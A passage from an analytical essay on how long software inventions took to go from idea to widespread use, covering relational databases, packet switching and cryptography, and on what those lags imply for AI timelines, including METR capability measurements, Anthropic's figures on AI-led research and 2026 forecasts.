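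In comments published with the study, the economists David Brownstone and Kenneth Flamm both objected that it had no data on prices. Falling prices could explain why so many sites moved in the early 1990s, but they do not easily explain why laboratories moved before banks, since both could buy the same equipment. Flamm's doubts about the measurements are harder to answer. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred how complex a site's systems were, and how much work a switch required, from the site's list of software. Some sites may also have handed their mainframe work to an outside company, which the study would count as a switch.

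Brownstone added that waiting could be sensible if a site expected better tools. Bresnahan and Greenstein had also written, in an earlier paper, that many buyers chose to wait for the technology to mature. They concluded from their statistical model that switching became easier. But in their raw counts, switches completed within a year fell from 273 to 167 between the first and last periods they compared, and those that needed a longer overlap between the old and new systems rose from 84 to 165.

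### Redwine and Riddle's factors

Redwine and Riddle's case histories from the 1980s also point to the organisations that adopt a technology. Locklear lists 18 factors they identified, most of which concern managers, staff and budgets more than the technology's design:

| Critical | Hindering | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| A thoroughly developed concept | Slow spread within an organisation | Creators with a record of success |
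| A clearly recognised need | High cost in money or time | Contracts that call for it |
| Adaptability to different users | Purchasing rules that discourage it | Managers who understand software |
| Reports of good experience | Staff who feel threatened | Expert help close by |
| Committed managers | A technology that is easy to alter | Strong unmet demand |
| Training with many examples | | Simplicity |
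| | | A small step from current practice |

A technology can spread without at least one of the factors that Redwine and Riddle called critical, although they thought promoting it without them was virtually pointless. Pfleeger observed in the late 1990s that many teams were writing programs in Java while its standard was still changing, and that companies often adopted promising methods before anyone had shown that they worked. Some of these choices failed, leaving companies with programming tools that nobody sold or supported any more. Some factors on the list are also in tension, since a technology has to adapt to different users but spreads more slowly if they can easily alter it. Because the list doesn't measure each factor's effect, it is more useful as a checklist than for forecasting.

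### Standards, networks, incumbents and law

Disagreement over standards mostly delays widespread use, because buyers choosing between rival standards risk picking one that dies out. Client/server computing had this problem in the early 1990s, when buyers and sellers could not agree on what the term covered. Early agreement does not guarantee fast adoption, however, since IPv6 spread slowly even with a finished specification.

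Network effects slow adoption at first, as they did with the Web, and speed it up later. A lag measured to the first thousand users may therefore be long even for an invention that will soon have millions. Network effects were weaker for encryption on the Web, since a shop could protect its payment page whether or not other shops did.

An incumbent can refuse to sell an invention but usually can't stop others from selling it. IBM could not keep Oracle off the market. Telephone companies had more power over packet switching because they owned the lines. Mainframe makers eventually rewrote their important programs to run on client/server systems, which helped their customers leave mainframes.

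Laws and official rules can lengthen or shorten lags. The ban on commercial traffic over NSFNET held back the sale of internet connections, while American export controls weakened encryption without making it much less common. Governments can speed up adoption by requiring it. Pfleeger cites the US Defense Department, which made Ada its standard programming language, and the British Ministry of Defence, which required formal methods for safety-critical systems despite little evidence of how much they helped.

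### The main delay in each case

A lag is hard to attribute to one cause when a product faces several obstacles at once. Suppose a product needs cheap hardware, which will take eight years to arrive, and an agreed standard, which will take six. If work on both starts today, the wait is eight years, and agreeing on the standard sooner would save no time. If work on the standard can begin only when the hardware is ready, the wait is 14 years, and each year saved on either one shortens it by a year. The table therefore gives the cause whose removal would probably have saved the most time.

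| Case | Lag | Years | Main cause | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertext | Idea to product | 9 | Developing a working system | Yes: computers with screens were also expensive |
| Hypertext | Product to widespread use | 26 | Few people had connected computers | Partly: the Web's simple design and free release also helped |
| Relational databases | Idea to product | 9 | Making the software find data quickly | Only for IBM, which was also protecting IMS |
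| Relational databases | Product to widespread use | 4–20 | Users' work in moving old programs and records | Yes: IBM's late entry may explain as much |
| Packet switching | Idea to product | 11 | Telephone companies' reluctance to offer it | Yes: nobody had proved there was demand |
| Packet switching | Product to widespread use | 25 | Network effects and few home computers | Yes: rival standards and the ban on commercial traffic also mattered |
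| Public-key cryptography | Idea to product | 10 | Slow processors and few connected customers | Yes: the evidence is thin |
| Public-key cryptography | Product to widespread use | About 30 | Little demand beyond payments and passwords | Partly: certificates also put off small sites |

In three cases, technical work or hardware was probably the main cause of delay before the first sale. After the first sale, the number of connected users and the demand for the product mattered more. An incumbent was the main cause of delay only once, and law never was, though both added to delays that had other main causes.

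The explanation for the lag in relational databases after 1979 relies largely on the client/server study, because nobody seems to have followed individual companies as they left IMS. Moving to a new database required work similar to moving to client/server, including rewriting programs that ran the business every day, but this similarity does not prove the explanation.

### Causes that have weakened

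Cloud computing has removed much of the delay in obtaining hardware. A new company can rent a hundred computers for an afternoon instead of buying them, which shortens the lag from working prototype to first commercial product. Renting does not help if the program needs more computing than customers will pay for. Older companies were slow to adopt the cloud. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy institute, described adoption as "more broad than deep". The world spent $270 billion on cloud services in 2020, less than a tenth of its spending on information technology. That figure is old, and spending is only a rough guide to how much software runs in the cloud.

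App stores let a small developer reach customers around the world without printing disks or persuading shops to stock them. But Apple and Google must approve apps before listing them. This usually takes days, far less time than a drug trial, but a refusal can keep a product off most people's phones.

Automatic updates have had the clearest effect on how quickly software reaches widespread use, at least where a few companies control the software. Quantum-resistant encryption took about three years to cover more than half of the traffic from people on Cloudflare's network, reaching that level in 2025, but it spread more slowly where each site owner still had to act.

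Of the causes of delay, the work that users have to do has weakened least. In Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025), Greenstein describes a newer study with Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin of about 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps. They separated projects that extended an existing business from those that required inventing something new. Most firms built an app to extend their business, which was easy to justify because an app cost little and the firm could count the visitors it brought in. New kinds of service were riskier and often took years to pay off. Netflix needed more than seven years to find a reliable way to stream films on a large scale.

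The slow projects created more economic value. By the study's estimate, extensions produced about 6 per cent of the value created by these sites and apps, and less than 18 per cent even with a generous allowance for small firms outside the sample. The data are from 2013, in the early years of app stores, so they cannot show whether new kinds of service have since become quicker to develop. The sample is also biased towards success because it consists of leading sites and apps.

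Four media and entertainment industries and retail accounted for 97 per cent of the value from new kinds of service. Healthcare and most of manufacturing were not among them, although hospitals and manufacturers could use the same app stores and rent the same computers as Netflix.

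## What the software record implies for AI timelines

People who expect AI to change the world slowly sometimes appeal to the history of software. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Major computing inventions took decades to go from idea to widespread use.
2. AI is an invention of the same kind.
3. The idea that will make AI transformative is recent, or nobody has had it yet.
4. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, is therefore decades away.

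Few people defend all four steps together. In 2013 the journalist Timothy B. Lee stated the general rule that a breakthrough in computing typically takes 30 years to get from the first laboratory prototype to "commercial ubiquity" (quoted in The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag*). Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through the economy whether or not an idea is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, but he does not base this on how long software inventions took to become products.

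The first step holds for the four main cases, which took between 13 and 40 years. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because widespread use and economic transformation are different events. More than half of web browsing was encrypted by 2017, but this didn't cause anything like an industrial revolution. If AI transforms the economy through ordinary adoption, the transformation will probably take at least as long as reaching widespread use. It could come sooner if a few companies could transform the economy with AI that they run themselves.

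### The choice of starting date

Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years and Lee's 30 give very different forecasts depending on the event one counts from:

| Starting point | Year | Plus 17 years | Plus 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | 1975 | 1988 |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2003 | 2016 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2029 | 2042 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2034 | 2047 |
| A missing idea, if somebody has it in 2030 | 2030 | 2047 | 2060 |

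The four past events all concern neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from examples, but it could adjust only one layer of connections.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, trains networks with several layers by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the strength of one connection and then by the strength of another. The input is 1, the strengths are 2 and 3, and the right answer is 5. The network gives 6, so the squared error is 1. The method calculates how fast that error changes with each strength, then moves both a small step the other way:

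```
Effect of first strength:   2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6
Effect of second strength:  2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4
New strengths:              2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94   and   3 − 0.01 × 4 = 2.96
New output:                 1.94 × 2.96 = 5.74
```

The answer is now closer to 5. Training repeats this over a huge number of examples and connections.

AlexNet was a network for recognising objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics processors. In a 2012 competition, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a design for networks that process text. It calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word and can do this for all the words at once, so it trains efficiently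 on very large collections of text. Nearly all of today's leading language models use it.

The forecast of 2003 looks absurd if the product is a general assistant, but less so if it is a machine that reads handwriting. By about 2000, networks trained by backpropagation were reading more than a tenth of American cheques. The rule proposed for hypertext, that the product's job be written down before a date is chosen, is therefore hard to apply to any row of the table, because each paper described only a part that an economy-transforming system might use.

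Much of the delay between 1986 and 2012 was also due to factors outside the invention. The National Academies attribute the revival of neural networks to new algorithms, new sources of training data and large advances in computing power and memory. They treat AI as the standard example of a field that falls out of favour and returns, sometimes more than once. A single lag measured from one starting date describes such a history poorly.

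If the decisive idea is still missing, the 17-year lag is of little help in forecasting a date. Adding 17 years gives 2047 if the idea arrives in 2030 and 2062 if it arrives in 2045, and past software gives no basis for choosing between them.

Redwine and Riddle doubted that one technology's timeline could be predicted from others, so they would not have endorsed using the software record to forecast AI. Their sample, as Locklear describes it, included knowledge-based systems, a branch of AI that applies rules collected from human experts. In 1985 they placed it in the fourth of their six phases, meaning that usable versions existed but had not yet spread beyond their developers. They also found that whole fields matured slowly, because a field has to wait for its parts, while single concepts matured fairly fast among specialists. AI would count as a field and the transformer as a concept,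 so a forecaster using their figures has to choose one of these categories as well as a date.

### The first lags for AI products

Some AI products are now old enough to have lags of their own:

| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 36 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 10 |
| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Transformer, 2017 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3, 2020 | 3 |
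| Transformer, 2017 | Half of the world's internet users | More than 9 |

Companies were using transformers in products before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google put one into its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI began selling programmers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020. The lag from published idea to first commercial product was therefore two or three years, compared with nine to 11 in the four main cases.

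OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which is about one in seven people in the world, or one in five of those online. By this one company's count, chatbots have not yet reached widespread use, so the case is censored. Still, that is a lot of users for a nine-year-old idea. Oracle was only just coming onto the market nine years after Codd's paper.

Part of the speed came from earlier inventions. ChatGPT's users already had phones, browsers and internet connections, much as Berners-Lee could build on hypertext and the internet when he proposed the Web. People also choose ChatGPT as an example because it succeeded, which introduces the same selection bias as in the National Research Council's chart, but in favour of short lags. Still, ChatGPT shows that a product based on a recent AI idea can reach a billion people within a decade.

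### Capability, sale and economic change

People who disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. For car insurance claims, one person might predict when a model will first assess a claim as well as an experienced employee, another when insurers will be able to buy a product that does this, and a third when insurers will have changed their staffing, appeals and prices because of it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise separates the time until an AI system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world.

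The lag from published idea to working prototype is the part of the software record relevant to AI capabilities. In the four main cases, it was between one and five years. The decades-long delays came later, mostly after the first sale. Past software therefore gives little reason to expect a long wait for a capability once someone has published a workable idea for it. Homomorphic encryption fits this pattern because its 31-year wait was for the workable idea itself.

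Measured capability has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by how long a human programmer takes to do the hardest tasks the model can usually complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range from five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task for comparison would cost $8,000.

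Lee also points out that these tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Office work often depends on other people, its goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about its quality. He expects the capabilities researchers can measure to diverge further from the ones that matter to employers.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

That gap is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and divide its progress into methods, applications and adoption, each with its own pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of an application. He splits adoption into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later stage, adaptation, which requires people to change what they do. His example of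 adaptation is extreme personalisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed. They also think exam and benchmark scores are poor guides to economic effect, since a model can pass a professional exam without being able to do most of the profession's daily work.

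Electricity is a strong precedent for them. The economic historian Paul David described how many American factories first used an electric motor only to replace the steam engine that turned their central shaft, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, once factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work. The companies Bresnahan and Greenstein studied, which were slow to leave their mainframes, had to reorganize in a similar way.

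Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a November test in *Our latest work*. Kelly Hong of the institute gave six models tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the institute's index of capabilities, but none met the standard it expects of an employee. One small employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, since the models with the best scores still could not replace the staff.

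Business adoption was also low the year before. The US Census Bureau found in August 2025 that about 10 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 per cent two years earlier. The survey counts a hairdresser and a bank equally, so it is a poor guide to the share of work involved. It also predates the models of 2026.

Some critics accept the forecast but reject the conclusion. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The version posted to the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects do not make a technology ordinary, since they may be gradual only at first. This seems logically right, but it does not establish when the gradual period would end.

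A more direct reply is that AI might do the adopters' work for them. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI system could rewrite an insurer's old programs, draft its new procedures and train its staff, the same jobs that kept companies on their mainframes. New companies could also start with AI and take customers from the old ones without waiting for them to reorganise. Neither possibility removes the need for a regulator's permission or a customer's trust. So the dispute is about how much of the delay in adoption comes from work, which AI can speed up, and how much comes from the need for permission and trust, which it may not. Nobody has measured these shares, and they surely differ between a hospital and a software company.

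### A 30-year forecast for self-driving cars

In a passage quoted by the CCC Blog, Lee illustrated his rule with the mouse, counting 32 years from a 1963 prototype to Windows 95. The rule has had one good test, which is his prediction about self-driving cars. He took 2005 as the year of the first car that could drive itself long distances, and predicted that companies would introduce such cars commercially in the 2020s and that they would become widespread in the 2030s.

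The first half of the forecast was correct. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after Lee's starting date. The roboticist Brooks, who excludes services with a human safety driver in a front seat, found two American companies that qualified. In 2025 Waymo served five major cities, and Zoox served smaller areas in two cities. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026, and Brooks believed it would, but in May it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. The second half cannot be judged until the 2030s.

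In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent predicted that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. According to National Review, he and Lee bet on whether such cars would be widely available by then to people without a driving licence. Lee thought consumers would have to wait until the 2030s. He expected juries to punish carmakers far more heavily than they punish human drivers, and regulators to be even more cautious. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, because the cars were not widely available, though people in several cities could already hail one.

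This forecast from past lags succeeded, and was better than many engineers managed at the time, but that depended heavily on the starting date. In 1995 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues sent a modified Mercedes from Munich to Denmark with the computer doing most of the driving. If Lee had counted from that journey, his rule would have given 2025 as the date of widespread use, which was wrong. He could reasonably have dismissed the 1995 car because a person had to take over from time to time, but the rule doesn't specify whether such a car counts, so he would have had to judge that himself.

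The forecast also does not easily apply to other kinds of AI. Lee expected lawsuits and regulators to delay self-driving cars because a car can kill someone. The journalist Kevin Drum, whom The Dish also quotes, added that sufficiently cheap computing power was still a decade or so away. A chatbot needed no permit, and its computing could run in a distant data centre. ChatGPT went from launch to over a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Waymo was adding cities one at a time.

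### AI that helps develop AI

The strongest objection to estimating AI timelines from the lags of older software is that AI now does some of its own development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, saying it wanted outsiders to see how much of the work AI was doing. According to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent in March. It collaborated on more than 90 per cent and worked fully autonomously on none.

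"Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. To get the number, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The model was therefore grading its own contribution, and a different grader might have put the line between "leads" and "collaborates" somewhere else.

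The share of the work that AI does also does not measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be smaller, because people have to check the results, or larger, because AI also speeds up work that it does not lead.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate how much the company's AI development had sped up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in computing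 power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the team's reasoning.

Even the lower estimates would shorten a lag. Suppose an invention needs ten more years of research at the old pace. At a steady 1.7 times that pace, it needs 5.9 years. If the pace starts at 1.7 and rises by half each year, researchers do 1.7 + 2.55 + 3.83 = 8.1 years' worth of work in the first three years and finish about four months into the fourth. Whether the pace keeps rising therefore matters more than how fast it is now. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the rise over the next year.

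Older software had a mild version of this. Engelbart's group wrote and managed NLS with NLS, and hoped that each improvement would speed up the next. It still took them six years to get from demonstration to paying customers. NLS helped people edit and organise their work, but it could not write its own next version. AI differs from every case in the record on this point, so past lags are a weak guide to how long its remaining development will take. They are a better guide to adoption, which Anthropic's figures hardly measure. Anthropic's staff build AI, so they are about as unrepresentative of employers in general as the scientific laboratories that were the first to leave their mainframes.

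### Forecasts in 2026

The METR report led some forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

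| Forecast | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
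| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave 2027. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement linearly gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these methods draw on the same few months at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Before the METR report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November, so either something unusual has happened or METR's estimate is too high. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

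Mowshowitz thinks they have gone somewhat too far. Assuming nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May, before the METR report. Panellists estimated when most of them would agree that a commercially available system outperformed 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065. Superforecasters, people with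 strong records on other questions, gave 2047.

The panel's dates are conditional, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. With an 80 per cent chance overall, the unconditional probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. By the same arithmetic, the panel gave roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least 35 per cent before 2028 for a milestone that is in most respects harder. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, since different definitions cannot explain a gap that large.

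Recent results count against the slower forecasts, at least for the near term. The panel's median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability on METR's test. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

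The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Kokotajlo then brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). A forecast that shifts by a year or more every few months should have wide error bars, though the shifts since January have all been towards earlier dates.
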